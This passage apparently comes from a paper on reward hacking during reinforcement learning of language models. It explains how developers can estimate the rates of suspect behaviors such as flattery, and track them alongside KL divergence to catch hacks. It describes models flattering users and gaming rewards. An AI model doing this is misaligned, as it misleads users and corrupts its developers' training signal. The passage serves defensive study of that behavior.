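Developers can estimate much of this risk before reinforcement learning starts. For each behavior they suspect, they can sample answers from the reference model, measure how often the behavior appears, and compare the rewards of answers with and without it. The odds rule then gives a rough forecast for the planned β. The prompts should match those used in training and deployment, including any user profiles. Hard problems need a separate estimate because hacks on them mainly replace failed answers.

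A rate of zero in a sample doesn't rule out a behavior. If none of 10,000 answers shows it, its true rate could still be about 0.03%. At that rate, a training run that draws 160,000 answers would contain around 48 examples to reinforce.

If the behavior is too rare for developers to compare rewards, they can ask the model to produce it, as Shapira and colleagues did. But a sample like theirs, with 64 answers of each kind, can miss the answers that matter most. If 1% of agreeing answers use a very effective kind of flattery, there is a 53% chance that none of the 64 will use it, in which case the estimate of $m_1$ will be far too low.

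During training, developers should keep measuring both the total KL divergence (not the average per token) and the rate of each behavior on a fixed set of prompts. A sample of a thousand answers is enough to estimate a 30% rate to within about three percentage points.

If a suspect behavior becomes more common while the divergence stays nearly flat, training is probably amplifying an existing habit, and the developers need to change the reward or the reference model. If the divergence rises but the rate of every suspect behavior stays the same, the model is learning something that isn't on the list, which may be a useful skill or a new hack. The developers will have to read the answers to tell which.
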